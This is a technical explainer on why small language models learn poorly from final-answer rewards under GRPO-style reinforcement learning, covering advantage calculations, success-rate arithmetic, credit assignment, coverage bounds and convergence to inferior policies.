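# Why small language models explore poorly under final-answer rewards and settle on inferior policies

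## Background: training a language model on right and wrong answers

A language model is a program that continues text one token, or piece of text, at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict tokens in a very large body of text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more probable. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it.

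The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, mainly for correct final answers, raised a 671-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers disagree about how well the same method works on models more than a hundred times smaller, and about why it sometimes fails.

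### From a sampled answer to an update

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The language model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. An action is the choice of the next token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000, given the prompt and everything written so far. One complete response is a trajectory, or rollout, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

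An outcome reward arrives only after the rollout is complete, and is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training algorithm for small models, defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the training problems. With 0/1 rewards, the expected reward on a problem is the success rate p, the probability that one rollout gets it right. Training provides no correct solutions, so the model learns only from the rewards for its own attempts.

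Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns those rewards into an update by comparing attempts at the same problem. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts (64 per problem in that work, 16 in DeepSeek-R1), scores each one, and computes its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, and some versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, the part of the update from successful rollouts is ordinary supervised training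 on the model's own right answers.

Suppose a group has eight rollouts and two end in the right answer. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages of the two right rollouts add up to about +3.46 and those of the six wrong ones to about −3.46, so the total is zero.

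Now suppose that none of the eight is right. Every reward is 0, so the mean, every numerator and the standard deviation are also 0. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight advantages are 0. The reward then produces no update, although the rollouts still take computing time. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the same thing happens whenever all rewards in a group are identical, including when all eight answers are right.

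| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group |

A lone success therefore gets a large weight. This partly compensates for rarity, but only when the group contains at least one success, and how often that happens depends on the success rate and the group size. Under a 0/1 reward, a nearly correct attempt gets the same score as nonsense, whereas a graded reward can separate them. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of about +0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and +0.9, so the half-right attempt loses less probability than the failure.

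A final-answer reward does not separate good steps from bad ones inside a rollout. Under outcome supervision, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistake that later cancels out, the update makes the mistake more probable along with everything else. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, treats it as the central bottleneck in this kind of training, and one that gets worse as trajectories grow more complex.

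### Pass@k, entropy and two senses of exploration

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts on a problem is right. For a problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and papers usually report its average over a test set. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The final DeepSeek-R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 90.0% with 64.

Average accuracy predicts pass@k poorly because success rates vary between problems. The 7-billion-parameter model that Woodward and colleagues trained on physics problems began with an average accuracy of 39.4% on their easiest set. If every problem had that success rate, five attempts would solve about 92% of them, but the measured pass@5 was 65.5%. The model must have solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and both kinds tend to produce groups without a training signal.

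Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For one token position, it is the sum of −q log q over all possible next tokens, where q is each token's probability. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Entropy usually falls during training, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model is improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14B model trained on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to repair. By step 146, its entropy had fallen from about 0.51 to 0.30, and its mean reward from about 0.20 to 0.18.

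Researchers in this area use "exploration" in two senses. The first is finding at least one rollout that earns the reward, which pass@k measures. The second is producing attempts that differ from one another. Entropy gives a rough indication of this variety, and a count of distinct solution methods gives a better one. A model can succeed without variety, as when eight attempts all repeat one correct solution, and it can also try eight different methods and get a wrong answer from each.

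The same model can do well in one sense and poorly in the other. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes small models as a useful source of variety. In its method, a smaller model writes some of the rollouts that a larger model learns from early in training. An 8B model with a 4B helper reached 67.8% accuracy, against 63.9% with standard GRPO. The paper distinguishes this variety from the noise added by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities. Raising the temperature made training unstable and led to lower single-attempt accuracy later on.

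Training history, as well as size, affects how varied a model's attempts are. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that had been trained further. Methods that focus on refining promising attempts mostly maintained or improved the performance of the further-trained versions, but they barely changed the base models' performance or made it worse. The paper attributes this to the base models' more varied attempts. A fair comparison of small and large models therefore has to use models with the same training history.

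### What counts as small

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. At the usual 16-bit precision, a model with 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) takes up 1.5 gigabytes of memory and a 4B model takes up about 8 gigabytes, which is all the memory that many phones and consumer graphics cards have (Sood and Savelka, 2026, *Punching Above Their Weight*).

They also note that there is no standard boundary for "small". Earlier work they cite uses 100 million to 5 billion parameters, 1 to 9 billion, and anything up to roughly 30 billion. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the limit at a few hundred million, while *How Small is Enough?* (2025) counts any model that runs in less than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Papers on training and guiding small models also differ. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning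 for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) includes models of 360 and 410 million parameters, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) covers 1.5 to 7 billion, and *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026) covers 3 to 14 billion. DeepSeek-R1 draws a conclusion about "smaller models" from an experiment at 32 billion.

Two papers can therefore reach the same conclusion about small models without testing any of the same sizes. From here on, "small" means roughly 0.5B to 4B parameters, and results from models outside that range include the model's size.

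### The claim in three links

According to the claim this report examines, small models find fewer successes than large ones, so their updates carry less signal, and the algorithm attributes that signal poorly. As a result, training settles on a policy worse than one the same model could represent.

*L20-Edu-135M* (2026) shows how the argument typically arises. Its 135-million-parameter model solved 24 of the 1,319 grade-school word problems in GSM8K. It solved 21 after GRPO and 16 after a second run with longer responses. The paper suggests that successes were too rare to give the algorithm enough positive signal. That is plausible, but differences of three and eight problems between single runs show only that training did not help, and do not establish why.

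The claim that small models find fewer successes can be tested by comparing pass@k on the same problems across models of different sizes with similar training histories, with k near the group size used in training. Clearly lower scores for the small models would support the claim. Equal scores at that k would count against it, as would small models succeeding often enough on ordinary training problems for the deficit not to matter. The answer also depends on how difficult the problems are. The 14B model in *What Broke & Why* almost never repaired a bug, whereas a 0.5B model trained by reinforcement learning in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored 47.5% on GSM8K. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which this training worked best at the model's "edge of competence", on problems neither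 already solved nor out of reach. Whether reward is sparse therefore depends on both the model and the problem, and a small model encounters sparse reward on easier problems.

Small models might learn poorly from final-answer rewards because they get too few successes, or because the reward is credited to the wrong steps. The first explanation can be tested by giving a stalled model more successes and changing nothing else. If it then learns, scarcity was the obstacle. One way to supply more successes is to draw more rollouts per problem, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares 5 with 64 on weak, early versions of a model. It is harder to argue that poor credit assignment explains a difference between sizes, because GRPO spreads the reward evenly over tokens at every model size. The small models' right answers would have to contain more bad steps or lucky guesses, and rewards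 for individual steps should then help small models more than large ones. If small models learn well from outcome rewards as soon as successes are plentiful, poor credit assignment was not the main trouble.

Showing that a small model has settled on an inferior policy requires evidence that its training run has stopped improving and proof that a model of the same size and design can do better. A run that is still improving when the training budget ends is slow but has not settled. Runs can also stop improving in several ways, from reaching a true local optimum to entering a long plateau, and these call for different remedies.

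### The capacity explanation

The main rival explanation is that small models lack the capacity to represent the better policy. If so, more successes or finer rewards would not help. DeepSeek's account tends to support this explanation. Early in the project, its reinforcement learning runs on a 7B and a 16B model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Larger models improved, and DeepSeek concluded in *DeepSeek-R1* that success depends heavily on "the underlying model capacity".

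Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, directly tests whether the smaller model can represent a better policy. If a distilled model of the same size and design scores higher, it can. In the same report, a distilled 7B model reached 55.5% on AIME 2024 and a distilled 1.5B model reached 28.9%. A separate run of reinforcement learning alone, on a 7B model already specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3%. These models started from different base models than the failed runs did, so the comparison is loose, but it still shows that 7 billion parameters are enough for substantial progress on AIME. The failed models may have lacked coverage, meaning that they gave too little probability to good rollouts at the start. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a compatible result at 7B, where reinforcement learning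 stayed within what the base model could already solve given enough attempts, and distillation went beyond it.

The gap between distillation and reinforcement learning depends at least partly on how good each training recipe is, so it does not reliably measure how badly small models explore. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as notably more effective for smaller, less capable models, and *Scale or Reason?* (2025) calls it necessary for strong performance at smaller scales. The figures behind these claims are less decisive, and they come from models that are not small. Distillation averaged 71.55 against 58.45 for reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison at 32B, and led by only 60.71 to 58.91 in a comparison at 24B by the French company Mistral. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found reinforcement learning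 ahead of distillation from 0.5B to 7B, and also at 32B on the same base model that DeepSeek had used, with a stronger training recipe.

A failure to improve is also hard to interpret. Woodward and colleagues could not improve a 4B reasoning model, although their 7B model rose from 39.4% to 54.1% on the easiest problems. They suspect that the 4B model lacked capacity, but also that its developers had already optimized it so heavily that it had little room to improve. Separating these explanations would require training a less heavily optimized model of the same size on the same problems.

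## How the success rate limits what can be learned

A little probability makes the scarcity explanation exact. Suppose a model has success rate p on a problem, and the algorithm draws G independent rollouts. Each one fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and all of them succeed with probability p^G. Either outcome leaves GRPO without an update, so:

probability of a zero-advantage group = (1 − p)^G + p^G

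Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, use this formula to decide which problems are too easy or too hard to deserve full weight in training. On a hard problem p^G is negligible, and nearly all the lost groups are ones in which every rollout fails:

| Success rate p | Chance that all 8 rollouts fail | Chance that all 64 rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.53 |
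| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.94 |

When the success rate p is small, the chance that all G rollouts in a group fail is close to e^(−pG), so it depends on pG, the expected number of successes in the group. Half of all groups contain no success when pG is about 0.7, which corresponds to a success rate of about 8% with 8 rollouts and 1% with 64. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group would need almost 700 rollouts to have an even chance of containing at least one success.

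A larger group gives the model more attempts at a single problem, but it does not make successes more common. On problems with a 1% success rate, 64 rollouts yield 0.64 successes on average, whether they all go to one problem or are split among eight. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GSM8K problem that Llama 3.2 3B first solved on its tenth attempt. A group of eight would have contained only failures. On the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, the same model needed at least eight attempts for more than 28% of problems. Some of these problems probably took that many attempts because of bad luck rather than great difficulty, since a model with a 10% success rate on a problem fails all of its first seven attempts 48% of the time. Such a problem may well produce a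 signal the next time it comes up in training.

It is harder to show that all-fail groups hold back the final model. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems with no correct rollout across checkpoints of two GRPO variants and found a correlation of −0.86 with relative performance. But a better model would leave fewer problems unsolved even if all-fail groups did not hold it back, so the correlation is weak evidence that they do.

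### Small gaps in step reliability become large gaps in success

In a long solution, a low success rate can come from small errors that add up. If a model gets each step right with probability s, and one mistake ruins the answer, it completes t steps with probability s^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how a modest gain in step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. The same arithmetic works against a slightly less reliable model:

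| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Chance that all 8 rollouts fail, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.0006 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.96 |

On a 50-step problem, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 almost always produces an update, while a model with probability 0.95 produces one about half the time. On a 10-step problem, the more reliable model succeeds so often that 45% of its groups of eight attempts contain no failures and therefore produce no update, compared with only 2% of the less reliable model's groups. A weaker model therefore gets less signal from long problems but can get more from short ones.

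The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from this. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named a word each turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Models of 8B and above were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

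Step accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a perfect history, and it fell further as they added errors. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this sensitivity to past errors. So s^t overestimates the chance of success when reliability declines over a long response, and underestimates it when a model notices and corrects its mistakes, as reasoning models often do.

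Steps also differ in difficulty. A model that has a 0.99 chance of getting each of 49 steps right and a 0.10 chance on one other step succeeds 6% of the time, about as often as a model with a 0.95 chance on each of 50 steps. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is slightly unreliable at every step or is missing one necessary idea.

### One advantage for every token

Even when a group contains a success, the algorithm still has to determine which steps caused it. Ideally, a step's credit would be how much it changes the chance of a right answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers published up to July 2026, proposes measuring this by returning to the state just before the step, substituting an alternative drawn from a stated distribution, letting the model continue from both under the same conditions, and averaging the difference in final reward. The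 survey shows that without such reruns or strong assumptions, a record of texts and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. This problem is greatest for agents that only partly observe their environment.

GRPO makes no such comparison. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives it from REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises or lowers the log-probability of each action in proportion to the reward that follows. An outcome reward arrives only at the end of a response, so the same reward follows every token, and GRPO therefore gives every token the same advantage. Some older algorithms can assign different advantages to different positions because they train a second network, called a critic, to re-estimate the chance of success as the response unfolds.

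A small example shows the effect. Suppose half of a model's rollouts begin with a sound set-up, which leads to the right answer 10% of the time, and half begin with a flawed one, which never does. The overall success rate is 5%. Nine out of ten rollouts with the sound set-up fail, and when they share a group with a success, the update makes their sound set-up less probable. Measured against the true mean reward, the average credit still has the correct sign:

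- sound set-up: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × (−0.05) = +0.05
- flawed set-up: −0.05

REINFORCE works because its credit estimates are right on average, but they are noisy. If the sound set-up led to the right answer 80% of the time, its average credit would be +0.40. Estimating its credit with the same relative precision takes about 36 times as many rollouts when it leads to the right answer 10% of the time as when it does so 80% of the time.

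Adding up the advantages in a group shows another reason why few successes make for poor credit. Let f be the share of rollouts that are right, and let a rollout's "direction" be the change in the model's parameters that would make that rollout more probable. Leaving aside clipping, drift penalties and adjustments for length, GRPO's update is:

√(f(1 − f)) × (average direction of right rollouts − average direction of wrong rollouts)

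When many rollouts are correct, their accidental features, such as a needless detour or two errors that cancel, differ and partly average out. If only one rollout is correct, its accidental features remain in the average. Mishra and colleagues measured the gradients of a 4B model training on GSM8K and found that they had only about two effective dimensions, whether each group had 2, 4 or 8 rollouts. The model still learned faster with larger groups, which they attribute to better estimates of the difference between correct and incorrect rollouts.

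This crude form of credit still works reasonably well for single responses of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, because few of the decisions in them are critical. The survey roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is 100 times worse for agents that take 100 turns. Methods that score individual steps try to recover the lost detail, but short mathematics problems may not need them.

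### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

An outcome reward also pays for lucky guesses. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the success rate into two parts:

p = r + (1 − r)g

Here r is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning, and g is the probability of reaching it some other way when reasoning fails. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random pick gives g = 25%. Open-ended questions can also have a limited range of likely answers. In the MATH training set, 24% of the answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10, and for those questions a random pick from that range is right 4.8% of the time.

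On such a problem, a model that reasons its way to the answer half the time gets 95% of its successes from reasoning. A model that does so 1% of the time has a success rate of 5.7%, and only 18% of its successes come from reasoning, while the rest are guesses. GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1.00 for each success in a group with eight. It therefore gives each success the most weight when successes are rare, which is also when most of them are guesses.

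It is uncertain how much lucky guesses matter outside multiple choice. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of the MATH problems as having a limited range of answers, but for more than half of those, a random guess is right 1% of the time or less. Models do not guess uniformly, so the true rates could be higher or lower. To test the explanation, they trained a 0.5B model with the same weight for every success, regardless of how many successes were in its group. It averaged 36.6 over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2 for standard GRPO. The gains came mainly from questions with few possible answers, as the explanation predicts, while the score on the 500-problem MATH test fell from 56.6 to 53.6. However, DAPO, a GRPO variant with a different set of changes, averaged 36.3, so it is unclear whether the benefit comes from discouraging guesses.

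### Slow learning when the reward barely varies

Bad luck in sampling is not the only obstacle. Even an algorithm that could compute the exact average over all possible rollouts would learn slowly from a problem whose reward hardly varies. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a single prompt:

size of the expected gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

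L is the length of the response in tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The factor γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The theorem applies to any bounded reward and to any model that turns its outputs into token probabilities with a softmax function. The theorem holds however low the average reward is, so a model can be far from optimal and still get almost no gradient. A similar bound holds for PPO, the algorithm that GRPO is based on.

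With 0/1 rewards and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average directions of right and wrong rollouts, where p is the success rate. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.001 at 0.1%, a 250-fold drop. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) points out that GRPO's division changes the factor to √(p(1 − p)), which reduces the drop to 16-fold. But this smaller drop requires groups large enough to contain successes reliably. With groups of 8, most groups at 0.1% contain no successes and contribute nothing, so the average factor is about 175 times smaller than at 50%. Normalization therefore recovers little when both the success rate and the group size are small.

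Razin and colleagues tested whether the small gradients themselves hinder learning. They built three classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels. Then they rewarded only one label per example, which for some examples was a label the network had learned to avoid. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels succeeded quickly.

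A proof for a simplified linear model shows that reinforcement learning needs a number of steps at least proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training needs at most a number proportional to ln(1/σ). If the success rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the bound for reinforcement learning grows about a hundredfold, while the bound for supervised training roughly doubles.

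Their language-model results come from older models, GPT-2 and T5-base, and mostly from graded rewards. Three of the seven datasets contained many prompts for which the reward was low and almost never varied. On one of these, NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning reached a test reward of 0.12 on its own and 0.54 after supervised training. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus did not close the gap.

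### How coverage bounds the search

A better algorithm might find successes without relying on the starting model to produce them by chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) ask how much that could help in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They measure coverage with a coefficient C, the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability to the starting model's. If a problem has one right response and the best policy nearly always produces it, C is about 1/p, where p is the starting model's success rate, so a success rate of 0.1% gives a C of about 1,000.

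The analysis makes three main assumptions. The policies are linear-softmax models, which reweight the starting model's responses using a fixed set of features. The best policy, defined with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, belongs to this class. The algorithm learns about responses only by sampling them. With enough features, any algorithm in this setting needs at least on the order of min{C, e^(1/(2β))} samples in the worst case, unless it checks the reward of a constant fraction of all possible responses.

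In the proof, one good response is hidden among many. To find it, an algorithm must either search a parameter space that grows exponentially with the number of features or draw about C samples from the starting model. Choosing carefully which responses to check can keep the number of reward checks small even when coverage is poor, but it doesn't avoid the sampling. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that needs a number of samples polynomial in C, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning in this setting.

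Exploring one token at a time can make the search far easier. Suppose the starting model gives the right token a probability of one half at each of 50 positions, and the best policy always picks the right token. The ratio of the best policy's probability to the starting model's is then 2 for each token, but 2^50, or about 10^15, for the whole response. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm able to restart from partial responses can have a running time that depends on the single-token ratio, provided that the best policy can be built up token by token within the model class.

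*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives a related result for policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes GRPO. In its model, training changes only a final linear layer, each prompt has exactly one right response, and some setting of that layer separates the right response from the alternatives by a clear margin. The number of reward checks needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the starting model's probability of giving the right response. If the starting model does no better than chance on a response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, the number of checks can reach the order of k^N. Rewarding the model after every token reduces this to the order of N × k.

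Assuming only one right response makes these numbers look worse than they should for mathematics, where a model can write a correct solution in many ways. The relevant probability is the combined probability of all correct solutions.

### Transfer between problems, and where size comes in

These results leave out much of what makes training work in practice. Razin and colleagues' proof that learning is slow assumes that progress on one prompt doesn't help with another, and the bounds on coverage describe worst cases. Training on problems a model can sometimes solve may raise its success rate on problems where every rollout used to fail.

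In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1B to 1.5B parameters on a single problem, with one rollout per round and the raw 0/1 reward in place of an advantage. GRPO's formula would always give an advantage of zero here, because a lone rollout's reward equals its group's mean. Llama 3.2 1B began with a success rate of about 10% on a GSM8K problem, so about nine in ten of its early rounds earned no reward. After about 200 rounds it was solving the problem every time, and its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from about 2% to 40%. One problem can hardly teach that much mathematics, so training probably drew out abilities the model already had, and some of the gain may come just from answering in the expected format.

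OLMo 2 1B learned its training problem but did not improve on the test set. When the success rate on the training problem was below 5%, test accuracy dropped sharply, although a GRPO-style advantage reduced that risk. Above 10%, extra rollouts sped up learning but did not improve the final test score. These thresholds are rough because Hu and colleagues used only a handful of training problems, but they suggest that small models can learn from outcome rewards when successes are uncommon, though not extremely rare.

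In this theory, model size matters only through the success rate and the step reliability behind it. The bounds contain terms for a network's sensitivity and features but do not tie them to the number of parameters. If a 1B model and a 70B model each solve a problem 10% of the time, both have a 43% chance that a group of eight attempts gives no learning signal. If scarce successes hold small models back, these models should struggle on long problems that larger models sometimes solve, and the handicap should disappear on problems that the small models solve about half the time.

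## Why training can settle on an inferior policy

Rare successes slow learning, but a model settles on the wrong behaviour only if that behaviour earns some reward and is easier to find than the right one. Correct formatting can be such a behaviour if it earns partial credit even when the answer is wrong. For example, suppose a model chooses among three strategies with the same probabilities on every problem. One never works, one is a shortcut that solves 40% of problems, and one is a sound method that solves all of them, so their average rewards are 0, 0.4 and 1.

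The model stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each strategy, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient of the expected reward for each logit:

gradient = probability of the strategy × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Because of the first factor, a strategy that the model rarely uses gets only a small push, however good it is. Two starting points show how much this matters:

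| Strategy | Reward | Start A: probability | Start A: gradient | Start B: probability | Start B: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0.59 | −0.100 | 0.50 | −0.160 |
| Shortcut | 0.4 | 0.40 | +0.092 | 0.30 | +0.024 |
| Sound method | 1 | 0.01 | +0.008 | 0.20 | +0.136 |

At start A, the shortcut's gradient is about 11 times the sound method's, while at start B the sound method's is almost six times the shortcut's. If each update adds 0.4 times the exact gradient, the sound method passes 50% after about 14 updates from start B. From start A, the shortcut takes over first, and the sound method's probability drops to about half a percent before recovering. It takes roughly 1,000 updates in all to pass 50%. Once the useless strategy has almost disappeared, the sound method's probability grows at a rate proportional to its square while it is small, so making it ten times rarer makes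 the recovery take about ten times as long.

Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes start A worse. The chance that eight rollouts include the sound method at least once is 8% from start A and 83% from start B.

GRPO adds another difficulty, because a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail produces no update. Suppose the shortcut always solves the same 40% of problems, and the model uses almost nothing else. Nearly every group will then have a uniform outcome. The exceptions are groups in which the model happens to try the sound method on a problem that the shortcut can't solve. With groups of eight, that is about one group in 20 if the model tries the sound method 1% of the time, and one in 200 if it does so 0.1% of the time. Each of these groups pushes the model strongly towards the sound method, so it can still abandon the shortcut, but its accuracy would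 stay near 40% for most of the run.

### Local optima, plateaus and early commitment

One possible cause of a flat learning curve is a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters raises the expected reward. The three-strategy example has no inferior local optimum, because the gradient for the sound method is positive whenever the method has a positive probability. Mei and colleagues construct one by leaving a situation out of training. The gradient for that situation is then zero whatever the policy does there, so training can converge to a policy that handles it badly. Their analysis gives every choice its own logit. A neural network uses the same parameters for many problems, so it could have local optima that this simpler setting lacks.

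On a plateau, the gradient still points toward the better policy but is so small that the run ends before the model gets there. Start A leads to a mild plateau. Early commitment comes from sampling noise. By chance, the model samples the shortcut often and the sound method never, and the updates then make the sound method too rare to find. Longer training can get a model off a plateau. Repeating the run with different random seeds can reveal early commitment, since some of the repeats should succeed. Neither helps with a true local optimum that every run reaches.

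### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In simple settings, training with exact gradients does not settle permanently on an inferior policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy in the tabular case, where each action in each situation has its own logit. The proof requires every situation to have some chance of being a starting point, and it does not limit how long training takes. Agarwal and colleagues note that gradients become vanishingly small near policies that almost always choose an inferior action, and they add a penalty for very low probabilities to guarantee a rate of convergence.

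Mei and colleagues supplied a rate for the unpenalized method. For a single choice among actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most:

5 / (c² × t)

Here c is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. If training starts with K equally likely actions, c is at least 1/K. In start A, c is about 0.005, and the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after some two million updates. The policy actually escapes after roughly a thousand, so the bound is very loose here, but the starting point does affect how long training takes. Mei and colleagues ran the exact update on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action began at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped those two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action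 and took more than 7,000 updates to escape.

Learning can be far slower when a problem involves a long chain of decisions. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a problem with at most three actions per situation and started with every action equally likely. Learning the right action in one situation depends on having learned it in others, and the number of updates needed is raised to at least the power 1.5 with every two steps along the chain. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 1,000 updates, the situation two steps later takes about 32,000, and the one two steps after that takes more than five million. The result shows that when rewards are delayed, learning can be extremely slow even with equal starting probabilities and exact gradients. Li and colleagues chose this problem to be hard, so it does not predict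 how long mathematics training should take.

Faster algorithms avoid these plateaus when gradients are exact. Natural policy gradient, the prototype for PPO, rescales the update so that rare actions no longer get tiny updates. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved that this rescaling can be harmful when the algorithm learns from sampled actions. Natural policy gradient then has a positive probability of converging to an inferior action, while plain softmax policy gradient still converges to the best action in probability.

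The difference lies in how quickly an algorithm commits to an action it keeps drawing. If the chance of trying anything else at update t falls as 1/t, those chances add up without limit, so the algorithm is certain to try something else eventually. If the chance falls as e^(−t), the sum is finite, and there is about a 50% probability that the algorithm never tries another action. The 2021 paper shows that, without outside information about which action is best, any algorithm of this kind either converges no faster than 1/t or risks settling on the wrong action.

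The theorem does not apply directly to GRPO because it assumes that every action earns a positive reward, so any action the algorithm samples becomes more probable. Under GRPO, the shortcut becomes more probable only when its group also contains failures. The theorem therefore makes early commitment plausible for language models without proving that GRPO causes it. It also gives a reason to train with several seeds, because several independent runs are much less likely to all fail than a single run is to fail.

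### Narrowing within a problem

The training objective alone gives no reason to expect language models to lose solutions, so whether they narrow in this way is an empirical question. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the ideal update for a single problem under a 0/1 reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This update would multiply the probability of every right response by the same factor. If right responses began with a total probability of 1% and the update weighted them twentyfold relative to wrong ones, each would become about 17 times as probable. Rare solutions would gain proportionally as much as common ones, and pass@k could not fall for any k. A fall in pass@k must therefore come from something the ideal update leaves out, such as limited sampling, parameters shared between problems, or the optimizer's behaviour.

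In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a 7B model to write mathematical proofs. Lean, a program that checks proofs, supplied the reward, so lucky guesses could not earn it. The model made 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. Training raised its single-attempt success rate on held-out theorems, but with hundreds of attempts per theorem, the trained model proved fewer theorems than the original. To see why, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs in each group of attempts by their initial probability and checked which had become more probable by the end of training. The proofs that were most probable at the start usually had become more probable, but the rarest almost never had. He and colleagues call this pattern "rank bias".

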